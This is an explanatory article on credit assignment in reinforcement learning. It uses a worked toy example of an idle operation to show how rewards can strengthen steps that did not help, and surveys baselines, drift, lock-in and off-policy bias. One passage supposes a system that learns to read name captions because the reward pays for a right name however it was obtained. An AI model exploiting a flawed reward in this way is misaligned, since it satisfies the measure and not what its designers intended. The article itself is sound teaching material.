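# Indirect credit assignment in reinforcement learning: how a reward for a goal can strengthen operations that did not help reach it

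## One reward and the many operations behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, without being shown the correct behaviour. It tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and changes so that better attempts become more common. Programs have learned to play board games and video games and to control robots this way, and psychologists describe much of animal learning in similar terms.

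A reward usually arrives after many steps and covers all of them at once. A chess program might make forty moves before it wins, and it then has to work out which of them to make more often. Credit assignment means deciding how much an outcome should strengthen or weaken each earlier operation. An operation here is any step a learner takes on the way to an outcome, such as an eye movement, an internal computation, a call to a subroutine, or a sentence of reasoning. Simple learning rules strengthen whatever was active before the reward, including operations that did nothing to bring it about. "Indirect credit assignment" is a convenient description of this effect, but it is not an established technical term, and researchers treat the effect as part of credit assignment in general.

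### A system that names people in photographs

Suppose a system must name the person in a photograph. It gets a reward of 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before it answers, it may look at the person's eyes, adjust the picture's contrast, or do both. Looking at the eyes raises its chance of giving the right name from 0.5 to 0.9. Adjusting the contrast does not affect that chance. This invented example is far simpler than any real recognition system, but a reader can check every figure by hand.

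In the standard vocabulary, the learner is the agent, and whatever it deals with is its environment. A state is the agent's situation, which here is the photograph together with a record of what the system has done to it so far. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is the rule by which it picks actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's goal as learning a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

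This policy involves chance. Suppose the system looks at the eyes half the time. It then adjusts the contrast in 80% of cases if it looked at them and in 20% if it did not. Those three probabilities are the whole policy, apart from the answer itself.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. There is only one reward here, so the return is either 1 or 0. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the system follows its policy. Before the system has done anything, the value is 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5, because the system looks at the eyes half the time. Once it has looked at them, the value is 0.9. An action value is the expected return if the system takes a particular action in a given state and then follows its policy, which here is 0.9 for looking at the eyes and 0.5 for not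 looking.

### What it means to reinforce

In his January 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky defined a reinforcement process as one in which some aspects of a system's behaviour become more or less prominent after a trainer applies a "reinforcement operator". The operator may affect only aspects of behaviour that have occurred recently, so it selects from what the system has already done and does not start new behaviour. The trainer must be able to recognise success but need not know how to solve the problem.

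Minsky's example is an animal that turns right with probability p and left otherwise. After a right turn that earns a reward, p becomes qp + (1 − q), where q is a number between 0 and 1. This moves p a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. With q at 0.8, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6.

In the photograph example, the system looks at the eyes (probability 0.5), adjusts the contrast (probability 0.8, given that it has looked), and then names the person correctly. The same formula raises the probability of looking at the eyes from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of adjusting the contrast from 0.8 to 0.84. It strengthens any operation that occurred and was followed by a reward, including the contrast adjustment, whether or not the operation helped.

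In the early 1960s Donald Michie built an early learning machine that played noughts and crosses. It was made of matchboxes, one for each board position, containing beads with a different colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a win, the operator added beads to every box used in the game, in the colour of the move drawn from it. If the machine made a bad move but still won, that move therefore received extra beads just as the winning move did.

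### Contribution and correlation

An operation's contribution is the difference it makes to the expected outcome, compared with a stated alternative. Looking at the eyes contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 compared with not looking, and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 compared with the system's usual habit of looking half the time. Both figures are correct, but they depend on the alternative, so the definition has to include it. Adjusting the contrast contributes 0 in either comparison. It is an idle operation, meaning that it accompanies success but makes no difference to it. Credit is misplaced when it strengthens an operation more than its contribution warrants, so any lasting gain in an idle operation's strength is misplaced.

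*Would I have gotten that reward?*, a paper by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, frames contribution as the question of whether the system would have gotten the reward if it had done something else, and presents a family of learning algorithms built around that question. The system cannot observe the answer directly. When it looks at the eyes, adjusts the contrast and gives the right name, it sees the result of that combination of operations, but not what would have happened with the same photograph if it had left the contrast alone. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* contrasts this with learning to predict. A learner that predicts rain and sees sunshine has seen the correct answer and can move towards it, whereas a learner that acts sees only the reward for what it did. Even if it could match rewards to actions perfectly, it still would not know whether another action would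 have brought a larger reward.

What a learner can do is collect many cases and compare them. Over 1,000 photographs, the system's policy produces the following results on average.

| Eyes | Contrast | Photographs | Right names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at | Adjusted | 400 | 360 |
| Looked at | Left alone | 100 | 90 |
| Not looked at | Adjusted | 100 | 50 |
| Not looked at | Left alone | 400 | 200 |

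The system adjusted the contrast in 500 photographs and named 410 of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.82. It left the contrast alone in the other 500 and named 290 correctly, an accuracy of 0.58. Accuracy differs by 0.24 even though adjusting the contrast has no effect on it. The difference arises because the system mostly adjusts the contrast when it has also looked at the eyes, which does raise the odds of a correct answer.

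Suppose a crude rule strengthened every operation present at a success by one unit. Over these photographs, looking at the eyes would gain 450 units and adjusting the contrast would gain 410. The totals would be close even though one operation is worth 0.4 and the other is worth nothing.

Whether this experience misleads a learner depends on what the learner records about its situation. In the table, accuracy is 0.9 with or without the adjustment for photographs in which the system looked at the eyes, and 0.5 with or without it for the rest. A learner can make this comparison if its record of the state includes where it has looked. Without that information, it must pool the two groups, and the adjustment appears to raise accuracy from 0.58 to 0.82.

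Another way to check whether the contrast adjustment helps is to change how often the system makes it. If the system still looked at the eyes half the time, its accuracy would be 0.7 whether it adjusted the contrast in every photograph or in none. If it instead adjusted the contrast in 20% of the cases where it had looked at the eyes and in 80% of the others, the correlation would reverse. Accuracy would be 0.58 with the adjustment and 0.82 without it, even though the adjustment would still contribute nothing. This kind of correlation depends on the policy that produced the data as much as on the operation, so it can change sign when the policy changes.

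Pignatelli and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a measure of credit guides improvement and how easily a learner can estimate it from experience. They describe action values, which most methods use, as a measure of statistical correlation between actions and outcomes. Action values are easy to learn and sufficient for choosing good actions, but brittle when the environment changes. Causal influence would be a more robust measure but much harder to learn, because it is difficult to recover causes from associations alone.

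Their small example distinguishes a good action from one that contributes to the reward. An agent makes a series of choices, and the first determines whether it will get the reward. Every later action on the winning path has a high action value because the reward is already certain. None of these actions contributes, because any other action at that point would have led to the same reward. The same is true of adjusting the contrast once the system has looked at the eyes, since adjusting it and leaving it alone both have an action value of 0.9. A high action value alone is therefore not evidence that an action contributes, and one has to compare it with the values of the alternatives.

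The field has not settled on a definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen statements of the problem from recent papers and find that they agree on the informal idea, but the papers measure credit in different ways, and many never define it formally. Contribution, in the sense used here, is one reasonable measure, and it suits the present question because it gives an idle operation exactly zero credit.

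### Minsky's question

Later papers still paraphrase Minsky's statement of the problem. A game such as chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, but each win or loss is associated with a vast number of internal decisions. If the run succeeds, he asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

Minsky first considered sharing the credit equally, so that if a game of chess involved one million decisions, each decision element would get one-millionth of the credit. He observed that this did work in some machines of the time, because the connections that received reinforcement were sufficiently independent of one another, but those machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He also quoted Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" for a whole game carried enough information to permit any learning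 in the time available. Newell wanted to break the problem into parts and reinforce subgoals as the program achieved them, and Minsky agreed.

His cautionary case was a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. The computer ran it on an easy task, such as combining two bits and storing the result, and recorded whether it succeeded. After each success, all the instructions in that program became more likely to appear again in the same locations, whether or not they had helped. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. After a series of modifications, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, it was only a little worse than chance.

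Minsky blamed the failure on credit assignment. An instruction works as part of a functional group, or subroutine, and the same instruction in the same location may be vital in one program and have no effect in another. He argued that credit can go only to these groups, and that reinforcing instructions one by one should not work well. His case is strong, but Friedberg's own group blamed the failure partly on the small steps the program took, since changing a single instruction usually has either no effect on a program's success or a very large one. Minsky accepted that this played a part. Friedberg's group also saw the later results as a sign that this kind of reinforcement could be the basis of a learning machine. Minsky replied that the improvements had only made the search more random, and that he would want to see results better than chance before arguing the point.

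Idle operations were a more direct problem in a later attempt. In the 1970s, John Holland began to develop classifier systems, collections of small rules that paid one another for services in an internal economy. Rules that produced good outputs received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them, which did the same in turn. *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts that this scheme was vulnerable to parasites, rules that grew rich by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. The problem proved hard to solve, and one camp of researchers abandoned local payments and selected whole sets of rules by their overall performance. This avoids having to decide how much credit each rule deserves, but it also lets an idle rule in a successful set survive with the rest.

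### Credit across time and across parts

Researchers have since distinguished two kinds of credit assignment within Minsky's "multitude of decisions". Tavakoli's 2021 doctoral thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines both. Temporal credit assignment divides credit for the outcomes of a sequence of experiences among the actions that could have led to them. Structural credit assignment divides credit for an action's outcome among the many components, or internal decisions, that could have been involved in producing the action.

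Both occur in the photograph example. The system looks at the eyes, then adjusts the contrast, then gives a name, and it is a temporal question which of these steps led to the reward. Giving the name also involves many parts. If the system is a neural network, many units are active when it answers, and some may carry information about the eyes and others about the background. Which of those units contributed to the reward is a structural question. *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues, 2021) revisits an early approach that treats every unit as a small agent, each learning from the same single reward.

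The arithmetic of idle operations is the same in both settings. An idle unit inside the network can take the place of the contrast adjustment. If the unit is active in 80% of the cases where the system has looked at the eyes and in 20% of the others, accuracy is again 0.82 when it is active and 0.58 when it is silent.

Neuroscientists describe the distinction slightly differently. In *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems*, Wang and Halassa (2021) write that an animal solves the structural problem when it credits the cues that lead to a reward and not the distractors that appear beside them, and the temporal problem when it works out which past cues and actions led to the present reward. They add a contextual problem, such as the one an American faces in London, who must learn to look right before crossing the street without unlearning to look left at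 home. Looking at the eyes could raise the same difficulty if some of the people in the photographs wore sunglasses. Wang and Halassa also explain that a brain would learn very inefficiently if it sent one reward signal to all its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and treated them alike, because different cues, contexts and actions contribute differently to the reward.

The temporal and structural questions are more closely related than their separate literatures suggest. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, by Agogino and Tumer, showed how to turn a temporal problem into a structural one. In their setup, an agent moves through a series of states, each of which has a small decision-maker called a node. All the nodes choose their moves at once, before the attempt begins, and the agent follows the choices of the nodes on its path. The problem is then to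 assign credit among simultaneous choices instead of successive moves. A node's contribution is the total reward minus what the total would be without that node's action. In their four-state illustration, the agent collects two rewards, R3 and then R4. Without the action of the node at the third state, the agent stops after R3, so that node's contribution is R4.

The result of the subtraction depends on what "without" means. In Agogino and Tumer's construction, removing an action ends the attempt. If the same rule applied to the photographs, a system without its contrast adjustment would stop before giving any name and earn nothing, so the adjustment would seem to contribute the full 0.9. If removing the adjustment instead means skipping it and carrying on, it contributes 0.

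### A correct reward with a stray effect

A trained system can also learn an unwanted habit because the reward itself is flawed, which is easy to confuse with misplaced credit. Suppose the designers want the system to recognise faces, but some of the photographs carry a caption with the person's name, and the system learns to read captions. If reading the caption raises accuracy from 0.7 to 1, it contributes 0.3 to the reward, and a good credit assignment method should strengthen it. The fault is in the reward, which is given for a right name however the system came by it. With the contrast adjustment, the reward matches what the designers want, but it also strengthens an operation that did not help produce the right names.

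A more carefully chosen reward could fix the caption problem but not the contrast adjustment, because even a perfect reward arrives after both operations and has to be divided between them. The contrast adjustment needs a better method of dividing credit, which would not fix the caption problem and might well make it worse, since the system would learn more quickly that captions are rewarded.

It may not be possible to tell which fault is present from the finished behaviour alone, but removing the operation and measuring the reward again will often show which it is. The reward falls when the system can no longer read captions, so caption-reading was strengthened because it helped, and any fault lies in the choice of reward. Removing the system's ability to adjust the contrast does not change the reward, so that operation was not contributing to it.

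Even then, a single accidental increase in strength may not last. A correct name strengthens whichever choice came before it, whether that was adjusting the contrast or leaving it alone, so over many photographs the two effects may cancel. Policy-gradient methods, which make sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed, rely on this kind of cancellation.

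## When misplaced credit averages out and when it persists

The cancellation that policy-gradient methods rely on happens only under certain conditions, and misplaced credit persists when one of them fails.

### The update for a yes-or-no operation

An episode is one complete attempt, from the photograph to the reward. In each episode the system performs a given operation (y = 1) with probability p and otherwise skips it (y = 0). The learner stores this probability as log-odds, θ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. Every value of θ gives a probability between 0 and 1, so no update can push p outside that range.

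Let R₁ be the expected reward when the system performs the operation and R₀ the expected reward when it skips it. The overall expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the expected reward changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

This rate is the gradient, and its last factor is the operation's contribution compared with skipping it. Moving θ in proportion to the gradient would improve the policy, but the learner cannot compute it directly because it sees the reward for only one of the two choices in each episode.

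It can still get the right answer on average by using the difference y − p. This is 1 − p when the system performs the operation and −p when it skips it, so adding a little of it to θ always makes the latest choice more likely. (In calculus terms, it is the derivative of the logarithm of that choice's probability.) Multiplying it by the reward and averaging over the two choices gives

p × (1 − p)R₁ + (1 − p) × (−p)R₀ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

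which is the gradient. Subtracting a fixed number from the reward leaves this average unchanged, because y − p itself averages to zero. The complete rule is

change in θ = α × (r − b) × (y − p),

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is the baseline.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE. He proved that, in networks of many randomly acting units, the average update follows the gradient with any baseline that does not depend on the choice the unit has just made.

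### One useful operation and one idle one

Suppose the system now decides independently whether to look at the eyes and whether to adjust the contrast, and does each half the time. Looking at the eyes still raises its chance of giving the right name from 0.5 to 0.9, and adjusting the contrast still makes no difference. The learning rate is 1.

In one episode the system performs both operations and names the person correctly. Without a baseline, each operation's log-odds rise by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the idle operation gets as much credit as the useful one. A difference in credit appears only over many episodes, because episodes with the useful operation succeed more often than episodes with the idle one.

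| Choice and result | Change, no baseline | Change, baseline 0.7 | Share of episodes: eyes | Share of episodes: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed, right name | +0.5 | +0.15 | 45% | 35% |
| Performed, wrong name | 0 | −0.35 | 5% | 15% |
| Skipped, right name | −0.5 | −0.15 | 25% | 35% |
| Skipped, wrong name | 0 | +0.35 | 25% | 15% |

For the contrast adjustment, increases of 0.5 and decreases of 0.5 are equally common, so the average change is 0. For looking at the eyes, the average change is 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1 per episode, which matches the formula's result of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. A baseline of 0.7, the system's average reward, gives the same two averages.

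The baseline reduces the noise in the change to the idle operation. The standard deviation, which measures the change's typical size in one episode, falls from about 0.42 to 0.23. If the learner averaged the changes from 100 episodes before applying them, its estimate for the idle operation would typically be off by 0.042 without the baseline and 0.023 with it, both well below the 0.1 that the useful operation gains.

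*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the baseline as a change from measuring how good the outcome was to measuring how good it was compared with what the learner expected. The baseline is often a running average of past rewards, but it can also be the average reward from several attempts at the same task. In that case, each attempt influences its own baseline, which breaks Williams's condition, but the effect is small. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that with G attempts, the update is (G − 1)/G times what it would be if each attempt's baseline came only from the others. With eight attempts, every step is an eighth shorter but points in the same direction.

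### The argument that errors cancel

*The Credit Assignment Problem* illustrates the argument with a company that has earned $100,000 in a quarter and does not know whether its chief executive deserves a bonus. The company can still pay the executive a fixed fraction of each quarter's earnings. Some payments will reward bad decisions, but over time these errors should cancel and leave the right incentive.

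The argument has five premises. The learner must see many episodes with the operation and many without it, under similar conditions, before its probabilities move far. It must choose the idle operation independently of the useful ones, or else use a probability p that accounts for the dependence between them. Separate parameters must control the two operations. The update must be unbiased, meaning its average equals the true gradient. Finally, for the idle operation to disappear, performing it must reduce the expected reward, because cancellation does not remove an existing habit.

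Demski doubts that the premise of many similar episodes holds outside simulations, because the learner's errors average out only if it returns to the same situation many times. A game-playing program can do this millions of times, but a company can't repeat a quarter under the same conditions.

### Drift from finite data

Each episode moves the log-odds of adjusting the contrast up or down, and these changes add up as a random walk. Over n episodes, the average change per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the typical distance of the log-odds from their starting value grows in proportion to √n.

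How much misplaced credit matters depends on how far the probability of the idle operation drifts while the system learns the useful one. With a learning rate of 1, and treating the starting averages as constant, ten episodes raise the log-odds of looking at the eyes by 1, which takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Without a baseline, the log-odds of adjusting the contrast typically move by 0.42 × √10, or about 1.3, over the same ten episodes. This is a larger change than for the useful operation, and it could leave the probability of adjusting the contrast at 0.79 or 0.21.

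At a learning rate of 0.01, the useful operation takes 1,000 episodes to make the same gain, but the idle operation typically moves by only 0.13, or 0.07 with a baseline. Averaging each update over 100 episodes would have the same effect. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives a general result for a related method, in which the pull towards the better action is proportional to the learning rate and the random spread is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

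Training for longer at the same learning rate makes the drift worse. Once the system always looks at the eyes, it has nothing useful left to learn, but it still gets one name in ten wrong. Even with a baseline of 0.9, the remaining variation in reward changes the log-odds of adjusting the contrast by about 0.15 in a typical episode, if the system still adjusts it half the time.

The equivalent process in biology is genetic drift, in which a gene variant that neither helps nor harms can spread through a small population by chance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) draws this parallel for language models that learn from several attempts at each problem, and finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of attempts. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) apply an equation from population genetics to the same kind of training. In their analysis,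 equally rewarded solutions drift until only one or a few remain.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The learner started with equal probabilities but came to concentrate on whichever output had come up most often early on. The reward did not favour that output, since any mixture of correct outputs earns the maximum. The other outputs are also hard to recover, because the learner can only strengthen an output that it tries. If an output's probability has fallen to 0.01, it has only about an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts.

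### Lock-in when every outcome earns a reward

Drift becomes more serious if the learner uses no baseline and gets a reward whatever it does, as the pigeons in superstition experiments got food. Every episode then strengthens whatever the learner has just done. Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 1 and happens to perform an idle operation several times in a row. The first performance adds 0.5 to the log-odds and raises p to 0.62. The second adds 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 and raises p to 0.71.

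The table continues this run and compares it with Minsky's formula, which moves the probability itself a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. The fraction here is one fifth, as in the earlier example.

| Performances in a row | p under the log-odds update | p under Minsky's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
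| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9999999999 |

Under the log-odds update, the learner has a 34% chance of making the same choice in each of its first four episodes, compared with 12.5% for a fair coin. Its early choices are therefore already making it more likely to choose the same way again.

The two rules behave almost identically at first but differ in the long run. After 100 performances in a row, the log-odds update still leaves about a 1% chance of skipping the operation, and a skip would lower the log-odds by almost a full unit. Minsky's formula leaves a chance of about one in ten billion. If the learner applies that formula to both choices, there is about a 5% chance that it never skips the idle operation. Other runs take longer to settle, but in all of them the learner ends up either always or never performing the operation. Since the average change in p is zero, half of all learners that start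 at p = 0.5 end up always performing it.

Williams showed that this older rule is a special case of REINFORCE with no baseline. The rule is certain to settle on one action, sometimes the worse one, even though its average movement is always towards the better one. He compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where a walker who tends to drift right can still end up at the left one. He saw a similar problem in simulations of units that choose a number instead of a yes or no. With no baseline and no negative rewards, such a unit could stop exploring before it had found a good value.

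Williams expected permanent lock-in for a wider class of yes-or-no units, including those that use log-odds. For the log-odds version, however, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the update can reach the best action with a constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant learning rate, with no baseline. The key step is showing that the learner never stops trying at least two actions. Its steps shrink as it nears certainty, so it commits too slowly to exclude every alternative.

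That guarantee does not cover idle operations, because the proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. Performing an idle operation earns the same on average as skipping it. The paper leaves this case open but conjectures that the method works there too. For a single idle operation that always earns the same positive reward, the log-odds of performing it wander indefinitely. The habit can eventually disappear, but the learner may spend very long stretches almost always or almost never performing the operation.

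When every outcome earns the same reward, a baseline can remove the misplaced credit completely. If the reward is always 1 and the baseline is 1, then r − b is 0 and the update changes nothing. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a similar case in which a learner samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. When all three agree, the update without a baseline still pushes the learner further towards that answer. Subtracting the group's average reward as a baseline removes that push.

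### How baselines affect where learning ends

Baselines leave the average update unchanged, so researchers long regarded them only as a way to reduce noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this by comparing baselines that make updates equally noisy. Their learner had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, it had a less than 1% chance of choosing the best action and an almost 88% chance of choosing the worst. They took the baseline that minimises noise and shifted it up and down by half a unit, which adds the same amount of noise in each direction.

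With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs reached the best action. With the lower one, some settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some runs with the least noisy baseline. The sign of r − b explains the difference. Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the learner strengthens whatever action it has just taken, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, so the learner makes its latest action less likely and keeps exploring.

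In a second test, the two actions were worth 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. The worthless action's reward minus the baseline was 0 − (−1) = 1, so using it strengthened it. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that settled on the worthless action rose from 5% at the smallest step size to 14% and then 22% at the largest.

These tests used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each change by the probability of the chosen action, so rare choices cause large steps. Chung and colleagues proved that a learner using the ordinary update with two actions eventually reaches the better one, but they also saw runs stay near the worse one for a long time. The two updates may therefore differ less in practice than the theorems suggest.

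Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explained the failures by how quickly a method commits, meaning how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the learner keeps taking it. The two columns of the lock-in table differ in this way. Mei and colleagues proved that a learner with no outside information can either be certain of reaching the best action, with its remaining shortfall shrinking no faster than 1/t after t episodes, or learn faster with some chance of failing permanently. A limitation of their analysis is that it assumes rewards without noise.

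*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that the natural policy gradient, a fast method, reaches the best action if the baseline is the current expected reward and the learning rate is suitably controlled. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. Noise reduction cannot explain the result, because the noise in the updates has no upper limit with or without this baseline.

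A baseline does not make up for every bad setting. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), which studies tasks where the reward drops suddenly at a threshold, a baseline steadied the ordinary update at a learning rate of 0.00001 but did not prevent failures at 0.0001. A near-certain preference for an action is also hard to undo. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), none of the methods tested helped learners that started out almost certain of a poor action to improve when the rewards contained no noise.

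### Operations that occur together

In the calculations so far, the system chooses its two operations independently. But in the original example, it mostly adjusted the contrast when it had also looked at the eyes, so accuracy was 0.82 with the adjustment and 0.58 without it.

If the learner uses the overall rate of adjustment, p = 0.5, in every update, the log-odds of adjusting the contrast rise by an average of 0.25 × (0.82 − 0.58) = 0.06 per episode. This is 60% of the average increase for looking at the eyes, and neither more data nor a baseline reduces it. The learner can correct the error by using the probability of adjustment that applied to each choice, which was 0.8 after looking and 0.2 after not looking. Within each group, the system earns the same average reward whether or not it adjusts the contrast, so the average change is again 0.

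A correct gradient uses these probabilities automatically, but it can still favour an idle operation if the system chooses whole routines instead of separate operations. Suppose each of the four combinations is a routine with its own score, and a softmax function makes each routine's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The starting probabilities are the same as in the original example. On average, a routine's score changes by its probability times the difference between its expected reward and the overall average of 0.7.

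| Routine | Probability | Expected reward | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look and adjust | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.08 |
| Look only | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.02 |
| Adjust only | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.08 |

The first two routines are equally good, but the one with the idle adjustment is strengthened four times as fast because the learner tries it four times as often. If the learner follows these averages until it always looks at the eyes, it will adjust the contrast more than 80% of the time, up from 50%. The gradient correctly points towards higher reward throughout, but the learner reaches that reward mainly through the routine that was already common.

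Lochab and colleagues prove the general result that when two solutions are equally correct, the more common one tends to pull further ahead. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse the same training method and conclude that the ratio between the two stays constant on average, so that only noise can change it. They disagree because they model an update differently. In Lochab and colleagues' analysis, an update changes the scores, as in the table. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar let each probability grow at a percentage rate that depends only on its reward, which would hold the first two routines at four to one. Even then, the system would adjust the contrast 80% of the time, because that habit already accompanied the behaviour that earned the reward.

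### Parameters that control more than one operation

Neural networks rarely have a separate parameter for each operation. In the extreme case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of both looking at the eyes and adjusting the contrast. The average change in that parameter is the sum of the two operations' averages, 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, so both become more likely at the same rate. Neither more data nor a baseline will correct this, because raising the parameter does increase the expected reward, even though adjusting the contrast contributes nothing to that increase.

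Partial sharing is more realistic. Suppose the log-odds of each operation are the sum of its own parameter and a shared one. On average, the eyes parameter and the shared parameter each rise by 0.1 per episode, and the contrast parameter does not change. The log-odds of looking at the eyes therefore rise by 0.2 and those of adjusting the contrast by 0.1. If learning continues along these averages, the probability of adjusting the contrast will be 0.75 when the probability of looking at the eyes reaches 0.9, and 0.91 when it reaches 0.99. Adjusting the contrast, which does not help reach the goal, keeps becoming more likely until looking at the eyes is almost certain.

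*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that a learner whose actions share parameters can still find the best action, under certain conditions on how they share them. This suggests that a useful operation can still be learned, but it does not show what happens to a harmless operation that shares parameters with the useful one. There seems to be little theory on that question.

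### Updates that are wrong on average

The averages also depend on where the data come from. Suppose the learner learns from another system's records, and that system adjusted the contrast in 80% of photographs, independently of whether it looked at the eyes. The learner's own probability is 0.5, so y − p now averages 0.3 instead of 0. Without a baseline, the log-odds of adjusting the contrast rise by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per episode, about twice as much as for a useful operation. The baseline now affects the average update as well as the noise. A baseline of 0.7 removes the rise, and a baseline of 1 turns it into a fall of 0.09.

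*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem in general and shows that adding a constant to the baseline in one such method has the same effect as training the learner to imitate the system that produced the data. In the example, a low baseline also has this effect, pulling the learner towards adjusting the contrast in 80% of photographs, as the other system does.

The usual correction multiplies each update by the learner's probability for the recorded choice divided by the other system's probability for it. The ratios here would be 0.5/0.8 for adjusting the contrast and 0.5/0.2 for leaving it alone, and they bring the idle operation's average back to 0. These ratios can become very large, so designers often cap them, which introduces another bias. With one such cap, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that a positive baseline makes behaviour more deterministic,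 the opposite of what Chung and colleagues found for a learner using its own data.

It is unclear how much these biases matter in practice. Random rewards should have no average effect under an unbiased update, yet some researchers have reported that training on them improved language models. One explanation is that a cap lets already likely choices gain more probability than unlikely ones, which would strengthen existing tendencies whatever the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on this as conflicting.

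### No pressure to drop harmless extras

Even if every other premise holds, reward on average neither strengthens nor weakens an idle operation. If a system already adjusts the contrast 80% of the time, perhaps because it learned by imitating someone who did, the reward won't, on average, make it do so less often, because the reward depends only on the name. The same applies to a superfluous sentence of reasoning in a language model's answer, if only the final answer affects the reward.

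Designers sometimes add a bonus for varied behaviour to prevent lock-in. In the equations of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, such a bonus steadily pulls the log-ratio of two equally rewarded options towards zero. This would bring the probability of the contrast adjustment back to 0.5, which would break up a fixed habit but still leave the system making the useless adjustment in half of photographs.

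For the learner to stop using the operation, the operation must reduce the reward. Suppose each contrast adjustment reduces it by 0.05. The adjustment's contribution is then −0.05, and the log-odds of adjusting the contrast fall on average by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per episode at first. If the learner follows the average changes exactly, it needs about 33 episodes to raise the probability of looking at the eyes from 0.5 to 0.9, and about 266 to lower the probability of adjusting the contrast from 0.5 to 0.1. At a learning rate of 1, noise would easily hide such a small average change for much of that time.

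Shared parameters limit what a penalty on operations can achieve. With partial sharing, the contrast adjustment's own parameter can fall until it outweighs the shared one, so the system eventually stops making the adjustment. If a single parameter controls both operations, any penalty below 0.4 leaves the system better off doing both than doing neither, so the useless adjustment stays. A penalty can also eliminate operations that help a little. If an operation raises accuracy by 0.03 but carries a penalty of 0.05, the system will learn to drop it and lose some accuracy.

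## Credit over time: discounting and eligibility traces

The updates so far gave every choice in an episode the same reward signal, however early the system made it. Many learning rules instead give more credit to operations that happened shortly before the reward. This is often a reasonable guess, since causes tend to come soon before their effects, but an idle operation can be at least as recent as a useful one.

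### Discounting

A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the learner receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on after a given moment, the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and one 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004%. An early operation that made success possible may therefore receive almost none of the signal, while operations near the end that did not help receive nearly all of it.

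Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) note in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* that a learner may average out these false associations given enough episodes, but that longer delays require more episodes. They tested this in Crafter, a survival game where early steps such as gathering materials make later achievements possible, and gave the whole reward at the end. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, scored close to random play with episode limits of both 150 and 1,000 steps. Their method uses a language model to judge which earlier events explain the outcome, then divides the reward among those events. It scored about twice as much as an earlier language-model method with the 1,000-step limit, and about the same with the 150-step limit. Because the division depends on the language model's judgement, an operation that looks relevant but did not help could still get a share.

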